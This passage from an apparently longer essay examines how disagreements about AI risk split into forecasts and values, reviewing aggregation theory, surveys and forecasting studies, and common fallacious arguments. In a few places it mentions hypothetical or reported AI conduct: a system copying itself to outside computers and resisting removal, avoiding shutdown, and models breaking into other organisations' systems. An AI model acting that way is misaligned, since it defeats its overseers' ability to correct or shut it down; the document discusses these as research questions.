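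Baccelli concluded that people's choices alone cannot reveal their beliefs about events they cannot influence. He is more optimistic in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), where he rejects the common view that this problem can be solved only when people can influence the events, and argues that it affects some models of belief less than others.

### Would your ranking change?

In ordinary arguments, we can use a simpler version of the imaginary method by asking someone who puts present harms first, "If this capability were shown by 2028, would your ranking change?" The question should name a specific capability, such as an AI system that copies itself to outside computers and resists for a month its developer's attempts to remove it. Because she is assuming that the capability has been shown, her answer doesn't depend on how likely she thinks it is.

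If she says yes, her ranking rests at least partly on a forecast. If she says no, it may rest on her values, but she may also doubt some other step between the capability and a successful effort to prevent disaster. We can find out by asking her to grant these steps one at a time. The table shows how four people who put present harms first would answer, if each has only the reason given:

| Reason for the ranking | If the capability were shown by 2028 | If it would also cause a catastrophe unless somebody prevented it | If money would also do a lot to prevent it |
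|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI won't arrive soon | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Such AI would be harmless | Stays | Changes | Changes |
| Nothing we do now would help | Stays | Stays | Changes |
| People suffering now have the stronger claim | Stays | Stays | Stays |

(The first row assumes that the person already thinks such AI would be dangerous and that prevention would work.)

We should also ask people who put future harms first whether they would switch to present harms if they learned that no such system could exist before 2100. Someone who says no may care as much about people in the twenty-second century as about people today, or may fear a catastrophe that could happen without such a system.

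The answers are only evidence, because people can be wrong about how they would react. Someone who promises to change her mind may find reasons to dismiss the demonstration when it comes, though agreeing on the test in advance would make this harder. By 2028 the systems in the demonstration might also be causing far more fraud, so she could keep her ranking because present harms had grown. To rule this out, we should ask her to assume that everything else stays the same.

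We also can't calculate her probability from a yes, because someone who gave the capability a 1% chance and someone who gave it 20% might both change their ranking. But people often don't need that number to know whether they should argue about AI progress or about ethics.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Two people who support the same policy may disagree about both the facts and the values. Suppose a proposed law would allow only licensed companies to train large AI models. One voter supports it because she expects very capable AI and thinks licensing would help to control it, but she believes that without such AI the law would just protect big companies from competition. Another supports it because he expects AI to remain much as it is and thinks licensing would curb its abuses. He fears that if very capable AI did arrive, the law would give a few powerful firms control of it.

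| | Probability that capable AI arrives | Value of the law if it arrives | Value of the law if it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 90% | +2 | −10 | +0.8 |
| Second voter | 10% | −10 | +2 | +0.8 |
| Average belief and average values | 50% | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Both voters support the law. But if an official averages their probabilities, averages their values and then combines the two, the law looks bad whether or not capable AI arrives. (The averages assume that a point on this scale means as much to one voter as to the other.)

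Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. His example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life. The others value that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an international organisation deciding whether to pay for the bridge should give their agreement no weight.

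He criticises the Pareto principle, under which an observer should prefer one option to another whenever everyone in society does. He thinks the observer needs reasons for her judgement, and that under this principle she can find them only in people's reasons for their preferences. If those reasons conflict, she has no basis for a verdict, though that doesn't mean the bridge is a bad idea.

People may be entitled to what they all want, whatever their reasons, but Mongin treats this as a different principle, about who has the authority to decide. A unanimous vote may give a parliament the right to pass the licensing law without giving an outside adviser any reason to think the law is good.

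*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the same point with a duel. Two gentlemen each value winning at +1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing (and dying) at −5. A man with these values will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is better than five in six. Both want to fight, so at least one of them must be badly overestimating his chances. An onlooker who knows this has little reason to count their agreement in favour of the duel.

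### Combining forecasts and values separately

A government might hope to avoid such confusion by dividing the work. Scientists would combine everyone's forecasts, representatives would combine everyone's values, and an agency would choose the policy with the highest expected value. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that no such procedure can meet all of these conditions unless one person dictates the group's beliefs:

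- The group chooses by maximising expected utility.
- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on its members' values.
- If all the members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
- The group never chooses an option if all its members prefer another.

The licensing law shows how the conditions conflict. Averaging meets the first four but breaks the last, because the group rejects a law that both its members want. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991) found that even when values can depend on the state, a compromise between two people can satisfy both expected-utility theory and the Pareto principle only under very restrictive circumstances.

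The impossibility result is compatible with separating facts from values in one person's thinking, because Hylland and Zeckhauser assume that each person already has independently defined beliefs and values. But their proof shows that a government that combines people's forecasts and values separately must sometimes overrule a unanimous public, unless it takes all its forecasts from one person. This is less serious if the unanimity is spurious, because overruling the public may then be right.

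Gilboa and colleagues therefore keep the Pareto principle only for choices in which everyone agrees on the probabilities of the possible outcomes. They show that a group can meet this weaker condition by taking one weighted average of its members' beliefs and another of their values, so it can settle the two separately. They cite an example by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which every expert on a panel prefers one option but the panel's average beliefs and values favour another. Raiffa thought it right to follow the averages.

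The condition that a group should share its members' unanimous beliefs is also questionable. Mongin describes an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and both happen to draw white. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, because the other person probably drew black. An observer who hears both answers should conclude that the total is certainly even, since anyone who had drawn black would have said 90%. The two people would also correct themselves as soon as they heard each other's answers. Employees of rival AI companies could be in a similar position if each had seen one alarming result and didn't know about the other's.

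With a simple average of beliefs, the result also depends on whether the group averages before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose a test result triples the odds of capable AI for both voters. The first voter's probability rises from 90% to about 96% and the second's from 10% to 25%, for an average of about 61%. But if the group had averaged their beliefs before the test, it would have started at 50%, and tripling those odds gives 75%. A geometric average, which for two people means multiplying their odds and taking the square root, gives 75% either way. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group can both maximise expected utility and update consistently on evidence if it combines values with an ordinary weighted average and beliefs with a geometric one. Under some mild conditions, including a minimal version of the Pareto principle, this is the only way to do both.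 Using a geometric average wouldn't change the outcome for the licensing law, because the geometric average of the two voters' original beliefs is also 50%.

All these methods require the official to know what the voters believe, and she can't learn that from their choices. Suppose the first voter gives capable AI a 10% chance, as the second does, but cares nine times as much as the table shows about what happens if it arrives and a ninth as much about what happens if it doesn't. The law is then worth +18 to her if capable AI arrives and about −1.1 if it doesn't. She still expects +0.8, and all her other choices stay the same too. But the voters now agree about the facts, so their unanimity is no longer the kind that Gilboa and colleagues set aside. The average values become +4 if capable AI arrives and about +0.44 if it doesn't, and the group should expect +0.8 from the law instead of −4.

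## What people who disagree about AI risk disagree about

An official's arguments and her answers to direct questions might show whether she disagrees with her critics about facts or about values, but her budget doesn't. Researchers have studied both the arguments and the answers of people who argue about AI risk. Most of their evidence suggests that these people disagree mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and less about values. But the researchers have mostly compared people who fear an AI catastrophe with people who don't, rather than people who disagree about whether present harms should come first.

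### Taking podcast arguments apart

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) is the largest analysis of arguments. It used language models to study interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026, in which researchers and technology executives often talk for two or three hours. The models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then divided the summaries into conclusions and supporting premises. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions.

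The models sorted the premises into five types: factual (about the present or past), forecast (about the future), causal (about what leads to what), evaluative (about what is good or bad) and definitional (about what a word covers).

For each topic, the models then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and checked whether one person could consistently hold both. If not, they looked for contradictory premises and judged which contradictions would remain if the speakers settled the others. Koçak and colleagues call a disagreement a root if it doesn't depend on another one.

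For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. The models found seven disagreements between them, three of which were roots:

- whether superintelligence will emerge gradually (a forecast);
- whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones (causal);
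- whether the past success of countermeasures tells us anything about a risk that allows no second chance (factual).

The other four, such as whether developers can make AI safe by adding safeguards step by step, depended on the forecast. Koçak and colleagues see no clash of values here, because both men treat human extinction as unacceptable.

The table shows the average share of each type of premise among the roots of disagreement in three debates. The figures in brackets are the shares we would expect if every type caused disagreement in proportion to how often the speakers used it.

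| Type of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Causal beliefs and forecasts account for about two thirds of the roots of disagreement about existential risk, and values account for a ninth. The share for values is 5.4 percentage points lower than expected (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 7.9 points lower).

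Nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs are over forecasts. Optimists point out that earlier machines created new jobs to replace those they destroyed, and pessimists expect AI to break this pattern because it can do cognitive work. Speakers can still disagree about values. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate jobs. Two of their four root disagreements were causal, including whether the gains will be widely shared. The other two were evaluative, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent help for those it harms.

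The debate about human relationships concerns AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion-chatbot company Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute that, but he thought real human contact was better. Values make up 29.6% of the roots in this debate, far more than in the other two, but the guests also used more value premises when discussing it. The share for values is only 4.0 points higher than expected, with a confidence interval from 8.8 points below to 17.2 above. The share for definitions is 6.4 points higher than expected, which is also uncertain (from 1.1 below to 16.7 above). With just 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions to compare, Koçak and colleagues can't show that either difference is more than chance.

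### What the podcast study can miss

The finding about values is less secure than the one about forecasts. If we count all disagreements on existential risk, not only the root ones, values account for about 16%, very close to the expected share. The conclusions about forecasts, causal beliefs and facts still hold on this count, but the confidence interval for values now includes zero. Koçak and colleagues nevertheless write that their conclusions stay the same. The results for values differ because the language models often classified a disagreement about values as one that would disappear if the speakers settled some other question. These predictions may be right, since a person can call a pause in AI development harmful just because she thinks the danger is small, but nobody checked them with the speakers.

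Speakers also often leave their values unstated. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises, compared with about 9% of the factual ones, by assuming that each speaker's argument was coherent. Koçak and colleagues cite this inference in reply to the worry that they mistook silence for agreement. It only partly answers the worry, because a model filling in a missing value may well supply one that most people accept, such as that extinction is bad. Two speakers can share that value and still disagree about how much present suffering to tolerate to make extinction less likely.

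Two doctoral students checked the 200 arguments that the models had extracted from 30 summaries, and both accepted 196 of them without reservation. They did not check the later judgements about which disagreements were roots.

"Evaluative" also covers more than moral disagreement. When the models' labels were unclear, Koçak and colleagues classified disputes over whether a risk estimate justifies action as disputes about values. This fits Rudner's view, but two people can have such a dispute while caring equally about everyone who might suffer. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as good enough evidence.

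The models had to ignore differences of emphasis, which is the most serious limit when it comes to ranking present and future harms. Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, told Fridman that talk of aligning AGI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. The models paired this with the economist Paul Krugman's conclusion that current automation is no different in kind from earlier changes. They classified the two conclusions as incompatible but found no contradictory premises, because Krugman had argued about how many jobs automation was destroying and Ng about which problems deserve attention. The percentages therefore don't reflect this dispute about priorities.

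The coding can also split the view that present harms come first into separate topics. The roboticist Sergey Levine concluded that current AI is risky mainly because people misuse it and it isn't safe or reliable enough, rather than because it is too capable. The models coded this as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about the reliability of AI systems. They then compared optimists with pessimists within each topic, so they never compared Levine's views on the two topics with each other.

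Fridman's guests are also a selected group, and their interests affect what the study can find. The models assigned 209 conclusions to existential risk, 114 to misinformation, 57 to surveillance and privacy, and 50 to bias and discrimination. A similar study of speakers at an algorithmic fairness conference might find a different mix of disagreements.

### Opponents who both expect powerful AI

Jhrosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for an eight-week project in April and May 2023, and could question both groups. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned participants, all of whom were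 experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Because the definition was so precise, disagreements about what makes a future worth having did not affect the forecasts.

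Eight weeks of discussion changed participants' estimates little. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their estimates gave reasons unrelated to the discussion. For example, three of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs said that politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

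The groups' final median estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of about 170. Disagreement about whether highly capable AI will exist this century can't explain the gap. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. If the concerned group had adopted the sceptics' 90% and changed nothing else, its estimate of catastrophe would have risen slightly, to about 20.5%.

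One source of disagreement that Jhrosenberg and colleagues list is when AI would far surpass people in every relevant domain, which is also a question about capability. The other three main sources are how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These three are empirical questions, but a benchmark score would not answer any of them.

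The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on those that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the participants' forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. Many other measures of AI progress, and its near-term economic effects, seemed to be even weaker cruxes.

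The answer to a question can change one person's estimate of the risk a good deal and still leave most of the disagreement. In an illustration by Jhrosenberg and colleagues, a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks some event has a one-in-five chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate more than triples, to about 3.4%, but is still far below that of someone at 20%. If it doesn't, her estimate falls to about 0.4%. The researchers add that we should expect this, since two groups who knew of a question that would settle most of their dispute would probably disagree less already.

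The groups also differed in which questions they found most useful. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations, such as AI seeking power in harmful ways, and tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and had more questions about alignment research. This resembles the disagreement over whether a long chain of reasoning makes a danger speculative. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, so whom a person trusts may also affect her forecast.

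### The next thousand years

The groups' estimates were closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause a severe outcome within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Severe outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. Because both the period and the range of harms changed from the earlier question, we can't tell how much each change reduced the disagreement.

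Participants estimated the year by which AI would have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. This difference could give people with the same values opposite priorities. With a pure time preference of 3% a year, someone deciding in 2023 would give a catastrophe in 2045 about half the weight of an immediate one, and a catastrophe in 2450 about three millionths.

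Some sceptics still took the danger seriously. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. Another wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Koçak and colleagues cite a 2025 *Risk Analysis* article about the project as independent evidence that disagreements about AI risk are not mainly moral. They argue that months of discussion gave participants every chance to reveal unstated values. But the institute chose participants because they disagreed about the probability of catastrophe, then asked them to explain and defend their estimates. A participant who thought present victims had the stronger claim to help would have had little reason to mention it. The project is therefore good evidence about why people's forecasts of catastrophe differ, but much weaker evidence about their differing priorities.

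### Familiarity and persuasion

Perhaps sceptics haven't heard the best arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found some support for this in a survey of 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he contacted. Respondents who knew less about AI safety research were more likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation.

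However, the correlation between knowing this idea and rejecting the charge of overstatement was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, if people who are already worried read more about safety. The sceptics in the 2023 project could summarise the other side's arguments well but remained sceptical. Field gave each of his respondents one of four short texts, three of them about dangers from advanced technology, and found no clear effect on their views.

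Stronger incentives to persuade haven't worked either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament barely changed each other's views in four months of discussion, although the organisers rewarded them for sharing their best arguments. An official also can't just trust whichever side has been more accurate so far, because *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Accuracy on those questions may also be a poor guide to accuracy about extinction by 2100.

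A public event at Harvard changed its audience's forecasts about AI, but not clearly their priorities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 audience members' answers before and after the event. Their median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought reducing this risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two or three people.

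These figures fit the idea of a threshold, because someone who thinks 50% is already more than enough to justify her priority has no reason to change it at 70%. But 93% agreed at the start, so the share had little room to rise. The audience had also chosen to attend. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them.

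### What AI researchers forecast and what worries them

Surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Field reports that roughly 40% of them saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a University College London team's survey of more than 4,000 researchers. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that when the team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk.

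Both results can be true. A researcher may see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still name misinformation as her greatest worry, because it is already happening, because she can do something about it, or because she cares more about people who are suffering now. Her answer combines how likely, how bad and how close she thinks each danger is. Karanam, a member of the London team, answers the question in her title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with "Our survey suggests not". The 3% figure doesn't establish that, since a person who names one worry as her greatest may have others.

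Tech Brew (2025) gives figures on expected AI capability from what appears to be the London survey. It reports that 51% of respondents thought AI research would inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while the most common concerns were misinformation (77%) and the use of personal data without consent (65%). If the same people answered the questions about AGI and their greatest worry, at least 48% thought AGI inevitable but didn't name existential risk as their greatest worry, so expecting AGI evidently doesn't always lead researchers to put existential risk first. But the survey gave no date for AGI, so some of these researchers may have been thinking of the distant future.

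Both surveys are now fairly old. Grace and colleagues collected their answers in 2023, and the London team collected theirs in summer 2024 (*Visions, values, voices*, 2025). That was two years before AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

Survey results also depend on who is invited and who replies. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell objects that Grace and colleagues left out two leading conferences on AI and ethics, so their sample may contain too few people who study present harms. Mitchell was invited but didn't reply, and she suspects that those who reply are more junior or keener to be heard. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues caution that expertise in AI research is not expertise in forecasting.

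### Questions that mix a forecast with a priority

Some surveys ask about priorities, but their wording can make the answers hard to interpret. Grace and colleagues found that forecasts varied widely. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the survey's lead researcher, reports that respondents nonetheless agreed on the need to prioritise AI safety research. A researcher who thinks present harms should come first could also agree, since work on making today's systems safe may count as safety research.

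Field used a classification by Yampolskiy to try to separate objections about priority from technical objections. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed with one of the two priority statements, "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". This statement combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves worry, so someone who disagrees may expect AGI soon, or may expect it late and think we should worry anyway. The other priority statement, that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, is mostly an empirical claim.

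By contrast, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two percentages add up to 119, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. They may fear catastrophes that don't require AGI, or think researchers should study a danger even if most people needn't worry about it yet.

Field's results also bear on whether people form their values and empirical beliefs separately. Respondents who wanted to build AGI soon leaned towards believing that we can always turn off AI systems that misbehave (an average of 3.4 on a five-point scale), while those who never wanted to build it mostly disagreed (1.8). This belief may lead people to want AGI, or wanting AGI may make people readier to believe that they could control it. A survey at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

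On a more clearly moral question, the two kinds of view seemed nearly independent. Field asked whether some AI systems, now or in the future, might have a welfare of their own that we should care about. Agreement (57%) was only weakly related to respondents' other beliefs. He didn't ask whether present victims have a stronger claim than future ones, so we don't know whether views on that would be just as independent.

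A survey of people who work in national security came closer to measuring forecasts and values separately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) compares how likely respondents thought an AI-caused catastrophe was with how much risk they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. A majority put the risk at or above the level they would tolerate. According to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the survey had only 111 respondents, and the institute had support from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. More importantly, the survey weighs catastrophe against national leadership and leaves out present harms, such as faulty software rejecting a tenant.

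### No direct test of the ranking

None of these researchers asked people to rank present against future harms and then measured the forecasts and values behind the ranking:

| Study | Beliefs about the future | Values or priorities | What it leaves open about the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koçak and colleagues | Forecasts and causal beliefs in podcast arguments | Value premises, many of them inferred | Excludes differences of emphasis |
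| Jhrosenberg and colleagues | Detailed probabilities | Only participants' passing remarks | Doesn't compare present and future harms |
| Field | Agreement with technical statements | Statements that often include a forecast | Doesn't compare present and future harms |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Whether AGI is inevitable, with no date (if Tech Brew's figures are theirs) | Each person's greatest worry | The reasons for choosing that worry |
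| Kestin and Soares | Probability of existential risk | Whether reducing it should be a global priority | Doesn't compare it with present harms |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Perceived risk of catastrophe | Risk tolerated for leadership in AI | Compares catastrophe with leadership instead |

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments to test whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about present harms, but they did not examine why people rank one kind of harm above the other.

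Researchers could turn the London team's question about a person's greatest worry into a direct test. They would ask people to accept, for the sake of argument, each step towards a preventable catastrophe in turn, and record where their ranking of worries changes. We know a fair amount about why people give different probabilities of catastrophe, but without such a test we don't know what share of those who put present harms first do so because of a forecast.

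## Arguments that slide from one question to the other

People who argue about AI usually defend only their ranking, their forecast or their values, and leave listeners to infer the other two. That inference often depends on a premise that people would reject if it were written down.

### Four short arguments

One common argument moves from a value judgement to a capability claim:

1. The people whom AI harms today have the strongest claim to help.
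2. So warnings about very powerful AI are hype.

The first line isn't about what AI will be able to do. The second follows only with an added premise such as "whatever deserves less attention is less likely to happen", which is plainly false. A nurse who treats a bleeding patient first hasn't shown that the next patient's cough is harmless. The best repair is to change the conclusion to "so we should help those people first, whatever AI can do in ten years". Someone who also believes the warnings are hype needs evidence about AI systems.

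The reverse inference, from the size of a risk to its priority, can be reasonable. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thinks she is wrong, but accepts that if she were right there would be a strong case for spending the money elsewhere. Her claim is about the size of the risk, so it can support a ranking of priorities, though such a ranking is not evidence for her claim.

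A second argument is that AI is advancing fast, so present harms are minor. But if screening software wrongly rejects 10,000 tenants a year, a new model's higher test scores don't reduce that number. The argument works only if a harm shrinks when a larger one appears, but a larger harm can change only the smaller one's ranking. A better version is that AI is advancing fast, so a catastrophe may be closer than we thought and may deserve more of next year's money. This still requires that the new capabilities would be dangerous and that the money would help.

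Careless quotation can make someone seem to have argued this way. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than biased AI systems, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Without those last 14 words, his ranking reads like a dismissal of the harm from bias. Häggström complains that Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres left them out when they quoted Hinton in a 2024 paper.

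The third argument is about a person: "She doubts the forecast, so she doesn't care about the future." It assumes that anyone who cared would believe the forecast. But someone can care about the future and still doubt the forecast, just as a father can love his children and not buy shark repellent for a trip to a lake. Her doubt does give us reason to expect her to rank prevention low. To find out whether she has any other reason to rank it low, we can ask her how she would rank it if the forecast were true.

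The fourth argument is "He fears catastrophe, so he must be a longtermist." This would follow if the loss of future generations were the only reason to prevent a catastrophe, but most people also don't want to die in one. Häggström, himself a longtermist, has become less keen to use the longtermist argument for AI safety in public, because talk of people living thousands of years from now may make the danger sound less urgent.

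We can sometimes infer longtermism from how a person ranks preventing extinction against present harms. Someone who would put preventing extinction above every present harm, even if the chance of extinction were one in a billion, is probably counting future generations, since that chance of losing everyone now alive amounts to about eight expected deaths. If the chance were one in ten, we could infer almost nothing about their view of future people from the same ranking.

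A more elaborate version of the fourth argument relies on history. Gebru and Torres trace concern about AI catastrophe to a group of movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that they call the TESCREAL bundle. According to Häggström, Torres concludes that even safety researchers who want to slow AI down can't be trusted, because they would join the race to superintelligence as soon as they thought it safe. The history may help predict what some of these researchers want, but it is not evidence about whether AI could escape human control.

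### A survey about dates

The 2016 dispute between Oren Etzioni and the defenders of Nick Bostrom shows how people can bring a forecast into an argument that doesn't depend on it. The evidence, described in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, was a one-question survey that an association of AI researchers sent to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the fellows thought we would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

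Etzioni presented this as evidence that few experts believe AI is a threat to humanity. Set out in full, his argument was roughly this:

1. Of the experts who replied, 92.5% expect superintelligence in more than 25 years or never.
2. Anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon.
3. So few experts believe that superintelligence is a threat.

The missing premise is that nobody regards something beyond that horizon as a threat. Dafoe and Russell give a counterexample in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Stuart Russell, who does regard AI as a threat, took part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years". They also point out that, by the same reasoning, we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom's argument didn't depend on an early date either, since he thought people should start work on the problem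 well in advance.

Dafoe and Russell's own evidence is more relevant, but it too shows less than they suggest. Bostrom surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers about the consequences of human-level machine intelligence. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that it would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" for humanity. Since the figure combines the two answers, we can't tell how many saw at least a 15% chance of existential catastrophe.

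Etzioni's argument could be repaired by changing its conclusion. Inverse quotes him as saying that malevolent AI is reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more. He could then have argued that superintelligence is a long way off, so people can safely start work on it later. That argument needs a premise about how long the work will take, and a survey of arrival dates can't provide one. Etzioni didn't provide one either in his response, printed below Dafoe and Russell's article, where he apologised for having quoted an insult to Bostrom and welcomed their agreement that claims about AI risk need data.

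### The distraction argument

The complaint that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms is harder to assess, because it combines several causal claims with a moral one. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues, sets out the causal part in detail. In their version, such talk has four effects, and these effects draw attention away from the harms AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues ask of each effect whether it happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would in fact distract anyone:

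| Supposed effect | Does it happen? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI nearly octupled from its 2022 level | No evidence, and the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, as the money could help with both kinds of harm |
| Technology executives dominate debates about policy and call for self-regulation | Partly, but academics, politicians and others take part too | Probably not, as executives already had power and money | It could |
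| Companies steer public debate towards future risks | There is little evidence that they do | Companies seem to use other tactics | Somewhat, if they also play down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI | Not on the evidence so far | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. That is fair, though their evidence against it is also thin. To show that companies worry about present harms, they cite Google's decision to switch off an image generator that had produced historically inaccurate pictures. One embarrassing product tells us little about what companies say to legislators. They also cite Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the Californian bill on catastrophic risks, as evidence that politicians haven't turned away from the present. But the legislature had spent time on the bill and passed it, and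 one of Newsom's objections was that it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised models. (One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.)

The moral premise doesn't appear in their version at all. The conclusion that talk of existential risk "distracts" people already implies that their attention belongs elsewhere. A doctor who leaves a sprained ankle to treat a heart attack has moved her attention, but nobody would say that the heart attack distracted her. The full argument needs to be something like this:

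1. Talk of existential risk takes attention away from present harms.
2. That attention would do more good, or people owe it more, where it was.
3. So people should talk less about existential risk.

The first premise is causal, while the second is partly a value judgement and partly a claim about how large the risk is and what attention can achieve. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely and preventable could accept the first premise and welcome the shift in attention. The distraction argument therefore can't establish that present harms come first, because its second premise already assumes this. It can still be useful to people who already put present harms first and want to know what is drawing attention away from them.

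Häggström explains why even the causal premise is uncertain. If the total attention given to AI is fixed, more for one kind of harm means less for the other. But alarm about catastrophe might persuade people that AI as a whole matters more. Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, 80 of them on present harms. If alarm about extinction leads it to spend 200 hours, divided equally, present harms get 100 hours. Somebody who tracks only shares would see a distraction, because the share for present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, but legislators are spending 20 more hours on them than before.

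### What doomsday headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the causal premise in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

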